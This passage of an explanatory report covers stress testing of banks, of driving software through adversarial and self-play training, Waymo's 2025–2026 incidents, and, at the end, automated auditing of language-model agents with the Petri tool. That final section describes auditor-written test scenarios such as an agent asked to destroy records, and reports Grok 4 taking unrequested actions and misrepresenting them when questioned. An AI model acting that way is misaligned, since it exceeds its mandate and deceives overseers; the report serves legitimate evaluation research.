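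Several banks concluded that a combination of events was most likely to push them below the minimum capital. Most included a geopolitical event. The exercise also drew attention to the risk that insurers withdraw from an area or raise their prices sharply. Homes there may then lose value, and a flood or earthquake could leave borrowers unable to repair them. Some banks modelled a large increase in the cost of borrowing, which connects a bank's capital with its liquidity. The standard test, in which the central bank prescribes a severe recession for every bank, gives banks less reason to look for risks specific to their own business.

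But unemployment and property prices still caused most of the loan losses. This may be because they are the main dangers to New Zealand's banks, or because the banks' models were built around them, so that even a new kind of scenario had to cause losses through them. Banks that adjust the severity until they fail can also reach that target with a more severe version of an ordinary recession. Banks reported that the exercise improved their risk management, but nobody has yet compared their scenarios with a real crisis.

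The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise asked banks to find geopolitical events that would lower their capital ratios by three percentage points. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that means a loss of about €3 billion. One bank might lose that much because of sanctions on a country where it lends, and another because of a cyberattack or a jump in energy prices that bankrupts its industrial customers. Because the size of the loss is fixed, supervisors can compare the events that different banks identify. If many banks name the same country or supplier, supervisors can spot a danger to the whole system that no single bank would see. The geopolitical theme still limits the search, and a bank whose greatest weakness lies elsewhere could complete the exercise without finding it.

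### Adding AI to the scenarios

Supervisors now also have to consider what AI systems might do in a crisis. One concern is that trading agents built on the same few models, or trained on similar data, will react to bad news in the same way.

Suppose 20 funds each use a trading agent that has a 10% chance of selling heavily on a bad day. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least half of them sell on the same bad day is about 1 in 140,000. If they are all copies of one model and respond identically, the chance that all 20 sell at once is 10%. A supervisor who tests the agents one at a time will measure the same 10% in both cases. To see the difference, the supervisor has to test them together in a simulated market where each sale pushes prices down, since falling prices may trigger further sales.

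AI could also make bank runs faster. Silicon Valley Bank's customers still had to read the news, talk to each other and decide to move their money. An agent that manages a company's cash could do all of this in seconds, at any hour, and thousands of similar agents might act at the same moment. A liquidity test that assumes withdrawals spread over several weeks would then be too mild, and raising more capital might not help a bank that ran out of cash overnight.

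The Bank of England is considering an AI scenario for its stress tests and plans to include frontier AI, the most capable models, in a test in 2027. Such a scenario could involve several different shocks: share prices of AI companies might collapse, a model that many banks depend on might stop working, or trading agents might all sell at once. A bank that is safe from one of these could be very exposed to another, so testing a single AI scenario could repeat the mistake of 2023.

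Modelling the effects will be harder still, because no past crisis involved large numbers of such agents. A model based on how human traders and depositors behaved could be as misleading as OFHEO's old mortgage data. Supervisors could instead let the firms' actual agents trade with each other in a simulated market, as engineers run real driving software in simulated traffic. Firms would have to give supervisors access to the agents, and supervisors would need to repeat the test whenever the underlying models changed.

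## Does practice on rare scenarios make a system safer?

Developers can train a driving program on rare scenarios as well as test it on them, but it may learn to handle only the cases it practised. In simulation, programs that practise on generated hazards usually crash less often, and one study found that such training also led to safer driving on dangerous scenes recorded on real roads. The evidence does not show that it reduces crashes in actual road driving.

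### How an adversary trains a driver

*Adversarial training* pits two programs against each other. One is the driver in training. The other, the adversary, controls a nearby road user.

1. The simulator sets up an ordinary traffic scene, often from a recording.
2. The adversary chooses a dangerous move for one vehicle, such as a sharp cut-in.
3. The driver responds, and a learning algorithm adjusts it according to its score.
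4. The adversary adapts to the improved driver by looking for moves that still cause trouble, and the cycle repeats.

Without the fourth step, the driver would soon master a fixed set of hazards and stop learning.

The adversary also needs a setting for how hostile to be. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0, in which a traffic model suggests several paths for the other vehicle. The program estimates the score J that the driver would earn against each path, then picks a path with probability proportional to

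exp(−J / τ).

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours the worst case. Some invented scores show its effect:

| Other vehicle's path | Driver's score | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.9 | 0% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Cuts in, leaving some room | 0.5 | 0% | 27% | 34% |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.4 | 100% | 73% | 35% |

In the paper's experiments, a moderate temperature worked best. At very low temperatures, the driver faced the worst case every time, which probably made early training too hard. At high temperatures, the adversary chose almost at random and seldom exposed a weakness.

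### A language model as the adversary

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that processes images and text, as the adversary. The program picks the vehicle closest to the car and assigns it a manoeuvre based on its position. For example, a vehicle ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and an oncoming one makes a U-turn or strays into the car's lane. Gemini receives a bird's-eye picture of the scene and rewrites the vehicle's expected path as a list of coordinates. Other software then smooths the path so that a real vehicle could follow it.

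Gemini doesn't learn during this process. It responds to the scene in front of the car, not to a record of the driver's past mistakes, so the adversary adapts less than in the general method.

Chen and colleagues compared VILTA with two other training methods. CAT also uses an adversary, which picks dangerous paths from a traffic-prediction model. VLM-RL uses a vision-language model to score the driving, not to create hazards. All three drivers trained in one simulated town and took their tests there and in two others. These are averages over the three towns:

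| Training method | Crashes, hazardous traffic | Route completed, hazardous traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 70% | 25% | 85% |
| CAT | 57% | 63% | 29% | 88% |
| VILTA | 34% | 79% | 21% | 90% |

VILTA's lead in hazardous traffic is hard to interpret because the same Gemini-based editor created the hazards for both training and testing. Of the three drivers, only VILTA's had practised on this kind of attack. The tests in extra towns added new roads but no new kinds of hazard.

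Ordinary traffic gives a fairer comparison, and the results there are mixed. Systems trained with CAT averaged about 1.6 collisions per kilometre, against 4.8 for those trained with VILTA. But over all five towns, including two added in the supplement to *VILTA*, both crashed in just over 20% of ordinary drives. In one of the added towns, CAT-trained systems crashed in 27% of hazardous drives and VILTA-trained systems in 43%, even though VILTA's own editor had made the hazards.

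None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the hazards, since VLM-RL also differs from VILTA in how it scores driving. An experiment in the supplement, using recorded street scenes, comes closer. A driver trained without edited hazards crashed in 38% of the hazardous tests, and one trained with them crashed in 34%. The gain is small, and the test hazards again came from VILTA's own editor.

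### Dangerous scenes from real roads

The ADV-0 study has a better test. Its drivers trained on 400 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, and the researchers then searched other recordings for 500 dangerous or unusual segments. They looked for vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from a collision, paths that crossed within a second of each other, violent braking, and rare patterns of movement. No scenario generator had produced these events, and none of the drivers had seen them.

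When the surrounding vehicles could react, the ADV-0 driver had a near miss in 63% of scenes, compared with 74% for a driver trained on simple hand-written attacks, 83% for the CAT driver, and 90% for a driver trained on the recordings without an adversary. At the closest moment, the ADV-0 driver was on average 0.99 seconds from a collision, compared with 0.59 seconds for the driver trained without an adversary.

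A near miss here means coming within a second or half a metre of another road user without touching it, so a driver could also reduce its near misses by crashing instead. The larger safety margins make that unlikely, and a separate test counted crashes. On 100 unseen and unaltered recordings, ADV-0 reduced the crash rate from 20.9% to 15.9%. It also reduced the rate from 31.0% to 21.7% when those scenes included hand-written attacks that the ADV-0 driver had not practised on.

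This is good evidence that practice on generated hazards can help with events from another source. But a driver that crashes in one ordinary scene out of six is far worse than any commercial system and probably has many faults that are easy to fix. The same training might do much less for a car that already handles common hazards.

The study also offers a mathematical guarantee. Performance in real traffic is at least the performance against the adversary minus a penalty, which depends on D, the relative entropy between the adversary's traffic and the original traffic model:

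penalty = V × √2 × γ / (1 − γ) × √D.

Here V is the highest possible score and γ sets how much the driver values later rewards. The study sets γ to 0.99, which makes the penalty about 140 × V × √D. Even if D is 0.01, the penalty is 14 times the highest possible score, so the result guarantees almost nothing. It also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which might not be true in a black swan event. The case for ADV-0 therefore depends on its experiments.

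### Unusual situations that nobody wrote

In *self-play*, a program learns by interacting with copies of itself, as programs for chess and Go have done. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applied this to driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives them random destinations, and one neural network controls them all. The simulator has no scripted hazards and no designated adversary.

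Each road user has its own scoring weights for collisions, red lights and other factors, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. None can see another's weights or destination, so each has to cope with surprises. Their encounters produce traffic jams, blocked roads and difficult merges.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Since most driving is uneventful, the program discards up to 80% of the moments and keeps the most useful for training. Many difficult skills, such as merging three streams of traffic without traffic lights, became reliable only after 90 million km or more.

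The resulting driver beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on recorded human driving. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it caused and could have avoided five of them. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and they judged none of these avoidable.

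These results are impressive for general driving but are weaker evidence about rare events, because most of the recorded scenes are short and fairly ordinary. CARLA does include scripted hazards, and 20% of the driver's infractions there involved pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues think a driver could avoid these infractions only by overfitting to that type of scenario.

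The researchers also report that the driver travelled more than 3 million km between incidents in a long simulation, while Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures aren't comparable because every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the same driver, set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances.

Self-play, like a search algorithm, can combine only what the simulator contains, and Gigaflow does not simulate deep water. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all follow the same equations of motion and receive their goals in the same way.

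### Slower cars and narrow lessons

A driver can avoid many crashes by hardly driving. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) measured this by putting four drivers in ordinary recorded traffic:

| Training | Collisions | Route completed | Speed relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 23% | 72% | 100% |
| Hand-written attacks | 13% | 63% | 66% |
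| CAT | 18% | 67% | 80% |
| SAGE, the paper's method | 16% | 77% | 103% |

Training on hand-written attacks led to the fewest collisions, but the car also drove a third slower and completed less of its route. The table shows a 43% drop in collisions, part of which came from covering less ground. Per route completed, the drop was 35%. Training with SAGE avoided these drawbacks, perhaps because SAGE makes its attacks more severe and more frequent only gradually.

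The share of hazards in the training also matters. Chen and colleagues got worse results with one hazardous scenario for every two ordinary ones than with one for every four. In the town where the driver trained, the crash rate in hazardous traffic was 50% with the higher share of hazards and 27% with the lower. Reducing the share further made no clear difference, though three training runs per setting would reveal only large effects. *RiskStage* (2026) varied the share from 0% to 100% for three driving systems, with the length of training fixed. Practice on hazards could improve their driving, but a higher share was not always better.

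Drivers also learn the habits of their particular adversary. The SAGE study tested each driver on attacks from other generators, with these collision rates:

| Training | CAT's attacks | Hand-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The driver trained on each type of attack did best against that type. On CAT's attacks, the driver trained on hand-written attacks improved 68% as much as the CAT-trained driver. On hand-written attacks, the CAT-trained driver improved 43% as much as the driver trained on them. A good part of the benefit therefore carries over, but testing with the same generator used in training exaggerates it. All these attacks also involve vehicles behaving badly, and real roads have a much wider range of hazards.

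### Habits that work only in the simulator

A learning program exploits whatever the simulator allows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for use in Tartu, Estonia. Their early simulated drivers took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, until the researchers added a limit on tyre friction.

The driver also exploited a loophole at red lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the driver sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to go around it. These manoeuvres accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. Most of the others arose because their simulator and the CARLA test defined a violation differently.

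Copies of one driver can also develop customs that people don't share. In 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a give-way line, the Tartu cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although a human driver there would expect to go first. When the researchers hid the line, the behaviour changed in only one encounter, so the cars were evidently coordinating in some other way. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

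The Tartu driver scored 29 out of 100 on CARLA's test routes, against 93 for Gigaflow. The low score doesn't refute the Apple result, because the Tartu driver's network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on versions of CARLA's maps, and it rarely ran red lights.

Adding some human data to training may make a driving system safer. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps reduced the at-fault collision rate in simulated traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Training on a greater variety of roads reduced it further, to 3.2% with self-play on 10,000 maps and no human data. A low collision rate in simulated traffic doesn't show that people would find the car predictable.

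Engineers can make an AI driver less dependent on one simulator by varying the simulator's physics during training. Sisask and colleagues randomly changed how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10%, and hid the setting from the driver. Drivers trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator where cars respond differently. Since switching simulators can cause this much trouble, moving a driver to a real street needs careful testing.

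Neither team has moved its driving system from simulation to real roads. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real traffic, and in their simulator the car perceives everything perfectly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues postpone any claim about the physical world until researchers have applied techniques for transferring skills from simulation. They cite earlier work on walking robots and racing drones, whose surroundings are simpler than a city street.

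### What would count as proof

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing two versions of one system, trained for the same length of time and identical except that only one had practised on rare scenarios. Researchers would test both on real events that neither had seen, collected by people who had no part in building the scenario generator. They would count crashes and measure their severity, and would also check speed and safety in ordinary traffic.

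On public roads, such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a certain kind of emergency occurs once every 100,000 miles, and practice cuts the share that end in a crash from 10% to 5%. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version would have to face about 430 emergencies, which would take about 43 million miles. A big robotaxi fleet could drive that far, but the operator would have to carry passengers in the version it expected to be more dangerous.

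Replaying real emergencies in a simulator avoids that problem. If the events happened after training ended, neither version could have learned from them. The replay would need to run the complete driving software, including sensor processing, and the other road users would have to react as people do.

No published study appears to have made the comparison on real roads. The ADV-0 study comes closest. It took driving systems trained with and without an adversary and tested them on real events that were not in their training data. But the training and test scenes came from the same collection of Waymo recordings, and the simulator moved the other vehicles along recorded paths or by simple rules. *Adv-BMT* (2025) also tested its driving systems on unaltered recordings, but it took 100 scenes from a general collection instead of selecting rare and dangerous ones.

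## What happened when driverless cars met unusual situations?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had trouble in ordinary service with a power cut, floods, stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes. The company knew about all these hazards, but it had prepared for only some of the forms they could take.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Insurance Journal reported that robotaxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights on (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked Waymo what had gone wrong, and the company replied in a filing (Waymo, 2026).

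A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends the company's remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer before moving.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Cars detect the first dark lights and cross them for hours without notable problems |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own buildings have lost power |
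| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and sends cars to park or return to their depots |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. The commission counts such a stop when a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so staff had to fetch a car at most 63 times. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved.

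Waymo cautions that not all these stops happened at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in congestion or behind another stopped vehicle, and only a manual review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. This is a reasonable caveat, but Waymo gave no separate count for dark signals, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the stops happened there.

Waymo said in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Dividing the 1,593 stops by 7,000 wouldn't give a failure rate, because many of the stops had nothing to do with crossing a dark signal. The cars could evidently handle dark junctions, and the trouble came from how many of them requested help at once.

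### How the queue grows

In a made-up example, suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Suppose also that during a blackout, each car reaches a traffic light that is out every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in ten of them. A fleet of 100 cars then makes five requests a minute, but a fleet of 500 makes 25, which is more than the workers can answer.

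Once requests exceed answers, the backlog grows every minute:

waiting cars = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

waiting time = waiting cars / answers per minute.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 300 | 15 | A few at most | Seconds |
| 440 | 22 | 60 | 3 minutes |
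| 500 | 25 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |

Below 400 cars, the staff keep up. Above that number, even a small increase in cars makes the wait much longer, and going from 440 cars to 500 makes it two and a half times as long. The calculation is simplified because it leaves out two effects. A waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the growth in the wait, but it can also block other cars, which may then need help.

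A tester who sends one car to one junction where the traffic lights are out would see it stop, request help from staff, get an answer in 30 seconds and drive on. Repeating the test a thousand times would give the same result. To find the problem, the tester has to test the whole operation, including the staff, by simulating hundreds of cars, a blackout covering many junctions and a limited number of people to answer requests.

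Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That fits the example, in which the same rule is harmless in a small fleet but blocks streets in a large one, so experience with the small fleet would have been misleading.

The blackout was hardly a black swan for people who study these services. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, called the road conditions unusual but foreseeable. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith recalls that he and Matt Wansley had already urged companies and regulators to plan for emergencies that overwhelm remote staff. A federal advisory committee had recommended emergency scenario planning in late 2024. An engineer applying the HAZOP guide word "late" to the staff's confirmation would also have found this hazard.

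Smith noticed from pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately. He also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests had made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. Both changes should help in the next blackout, but other disasters could overload the same staff. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might block roads and also cut the mobile network, leaving cars unable to reach the staff. He and Missy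 Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, also want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

### A flood the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater it had already detected. The car ended up in Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). According to the recall filing with NHTSA, the defect was that a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo restricted its cars' driving on the day of the accident and decided on a recall four days later.

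Waymo had published a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac about two months earlier, so someone at the company had clearly thought of flooding, yet the cars still had a dangerous fault. The simulation doesn't establish which floods Waymo had tested or how its driving software had responded to them.

Thinking of a hazard is much easier than covering its variants. In a cul-de-sac, a car can stop for water with little risk. On a 40 mph road, stopping may get it hit from behind, so slowing down could look like a sensible compromise until the water is deep enough to move the car. Five depths, four speed limits, still or flowing water, day or night, and a following vehicle or none already make

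5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 variants.

A single cul-de-sac scene is one of them.

On 20 May, floods in Atlanta trapped Waymo cars even though the interim restrictions were in force. The company told the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), that the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory. One passenger said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road, which weather forecasts can't predict. The company then suspended service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

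The restrictions reduced how often cars would encounter deep water on fast roads, but did not improve how the cars handled it.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Starting in September 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but set off again too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why some of its cars drove on when they had been waiting for a school bus. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software began to classify some waiting cars as being in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in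 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Separate tests of the rule about stopping for buses and the feature for keeping out of their way might both have passed. The fault arose when the two conflicted, and only after an update to a third part of the software. Developers therefore need to rerun old scenarios after every substantial change. The side-by-side search used on ACAS X and TCAS would also suit this job.

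The fix may not have been enough. According to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into those vehicles in November 2026 to assess the fix. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it.

The fix may still have reduced incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty update was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that cars illegally passed 10 buses in the two months before the fix and 15 in the seven months after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had more than halved. Outsiders can't make the real comparison because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents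 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The inquiry is also not a finding that the fix failed.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is weak evidence of success, since schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Freeway roadworks caused a longer series of failures. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of such closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones from the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much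 priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Citing the recall notice, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Soon afterwards, another car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the resulting recall at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.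 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

The other recall that day concerned police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but the officer was then briefly obstructed and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A simulation in which the officer stays in full view would probably never have exposed this fault. Waymo had completed the software update for it by 6 November.

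| Hazard | Fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | New software, November 2025 | More violations, in unknown numbers |
| Floods | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April 2026 | Cars stuck in Atlanta on 20 May |
| Freeway closures | Freeway restrictions and operational changes after the April incidents | Seven incidents on 18 May |
| Freeway closures | New software, June 2026 | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
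| Freeway closures | Further update, 6 November 2026 | Three incidents on 9 November |

By June, Koopman already saw a pattern. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* argues that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, and that all three proved inadequate. Koopman doubts that a company can track every real-world hazard well enough to keep its cars away from them. The later freeway incidents strengthen his case. However, a quick fix that works leads to no further incidents or headlines, so we can't tell from these examples what share of quick fixes fail.

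In several of these cases, the car detected the hazard. It slowed for the flood and stopped for the school bus, but then a competing aim, such as keeping out of the way, led it to do the wrong thing. A test that checks only whether the car recognises water or a bus would miss such faults, so the scenario also has to include an aim that conflicts with the safe response.

### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. That was enough time to stop, since firm braking from about 44 mph takes roughly three seconds. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside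 marked crossings. The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's weak safety management.

People cross roads away from crossings every day, so the designers had left out a common situation. A search would have found it only if the simulator let pedestrians step into the road anywhere.

The Cruise accident in San Francisco in October 2023 involved a much stranger combination of events. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the accident for the company's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, but here it made the woman's injuries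 worse. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations.

The Atlanta taxi that pulled over into a flooded car park made a similar mistake with a milder outcome. Testers often end a simulation when the car crashes or stops, but these accidents are a reason to keep the simulation running, because the car's response to a problem can also be dangerous.

### A good average and bad exceptions

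Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. Rivers notes that the company has since claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes. Kusano's paper covers city streets up to January 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so it contains no evidence about closed freeway lanes.

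Deaths are harder to compare. Curry reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that Waymo had driven about 170 million autonomous miles by mid-2026. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than two deaths over that distance, and chance alone could easily produce none or four.

The low crash rate and the recalls are compatible, partly because unusual situations make up so little of ordinary driving. Here is an invented example:

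| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 297 | 59 |
| Unusual situations | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 68 |

These robotaxis are three times as dangerous as human drivers in unusual situations, yet they have 77% fewer injury crashes overall. The robotaxi is the better choice for a passenger on an ordinary day, but its engineers still have a serious fault to fix, which the overall figure doesn't show.

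The crash figures also leave out many of the failures, such as a car passing a school bus without hitting a child, or cars stopping in the blackout. Averages ignore timing. If 1,500 cars each stop for two minutes at different times over a year, few people will notice, but the same number of stops in one city on one evening can delay ambulances.

These incidents don't prove that robotaxis handle unusual situations worse than people do, either. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but the recall filing with NHTSA doesn't give the rate. A fair comparison would require counting how often each kind of driver encounters a stopped bus or a flooded road and how often each responds wrongly.

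### The failures that didn't happen

It would be tempting to treat each recall as evidence that scenario testing doesn't work. But incident reports include only the failures that testing missed. Suppose two companies each report ten accidents in floods, and that without scenario testing either company's cars would fail in 5% of floods:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Floods encountered | 10,000 | 200 |
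| Accidents expected without scenario testing | 500 | 10 |
| Accidents reported | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents prevented | 490 | 0 |

Company A's and Company B's incident reports look the same, even though Company A's testing was very valuable and Company B's was useless. Knowing how many floods each company's cars had met would help, but an outsider would also need to know how the software would have performed without the testing.

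Waymo's cars made more than 7,000 successful crossings at dark signals during the blackout, which suggests that they were well prepared for an individual dark signal. This count doesn't show how much of that success came from simulated blackouts and how much from ordinary driving experience, or whether an earlier version of the software would have done as well.

Incident counts also depend on how closely people monitor the cars. Bot Mutiny notes that Austin's school district documented 19 school-bus violations and Atlanta's recorded six. A district that kept no records would have reported none. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore report more failures even as its cars get safer.

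An operator could estimate how many failures scenario-based development prevented by running a version of the software developed without the relevant scenarios through every flood, dark traffic signal and stopped school bus in its logs, including the uneventful encounters. The estimate would cover only hazards the cars had already encountered.

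## How are language-model agents stress tested, and do they notice?

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model reads text, decides what to do and acts through software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company database. A driving simulator has a fixed set of disturbances, but an agent can receive any text. A tester who used only 1,000 common words could write 10⁶⁰ different 20-word emails. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to try.

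A scenario for testing an agent is a piece of writing. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refunds. A tester might write an email in which a manager, the day before an inspection, tells the agent to delete customer complaints. The agent may search the complaints database before it decides, so someone has to write the complaints too. If the agent replies with a question, someone has to write the manager's answer. A person could write all of this, but only for a few conversations a day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it automated the work because models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand.

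### A model that plays everyone else

Anthropic released an open-source tool for such tests, Petri, in October 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that the company has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has now passed its development to an independent nonprofit. The tool uses three models. The *target* is the system under test, the *auditor* plays everyone and everything the target deals with, and the *judge* grades the result. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the procedure, which for the refund agent would go roughly like this:

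1. A tester writes a *seed*, a short instruction such as "see whether the target will destroy records to protect its employer".
2. The auditor invents the company, writes the target's standing instructions and sends the manager's email.
3. The target replies or uses a tool, for example by searching for complaints. No database exists, so the auditor makes up the search results.
4. The conversation continues for many turns. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different message, much as the search on ACAS X replayed its seeds to return to an earlier moment.
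5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for deception, cooperation with misuse and other kinds of behaviour.

Petri's auditor adapts to what the target does, so it can follow up on a hesitant answer or apply more pressure. But it doesn't assign a probability to each message, and text has no accepted measure of plausibility like the Mahalanobis distance. Petri can therefore find faults but can't estimate how often they would occur in deployment.

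Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares leading models from January 2026. Two auditors each ran every target through 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and misrepresenting them when questioned.

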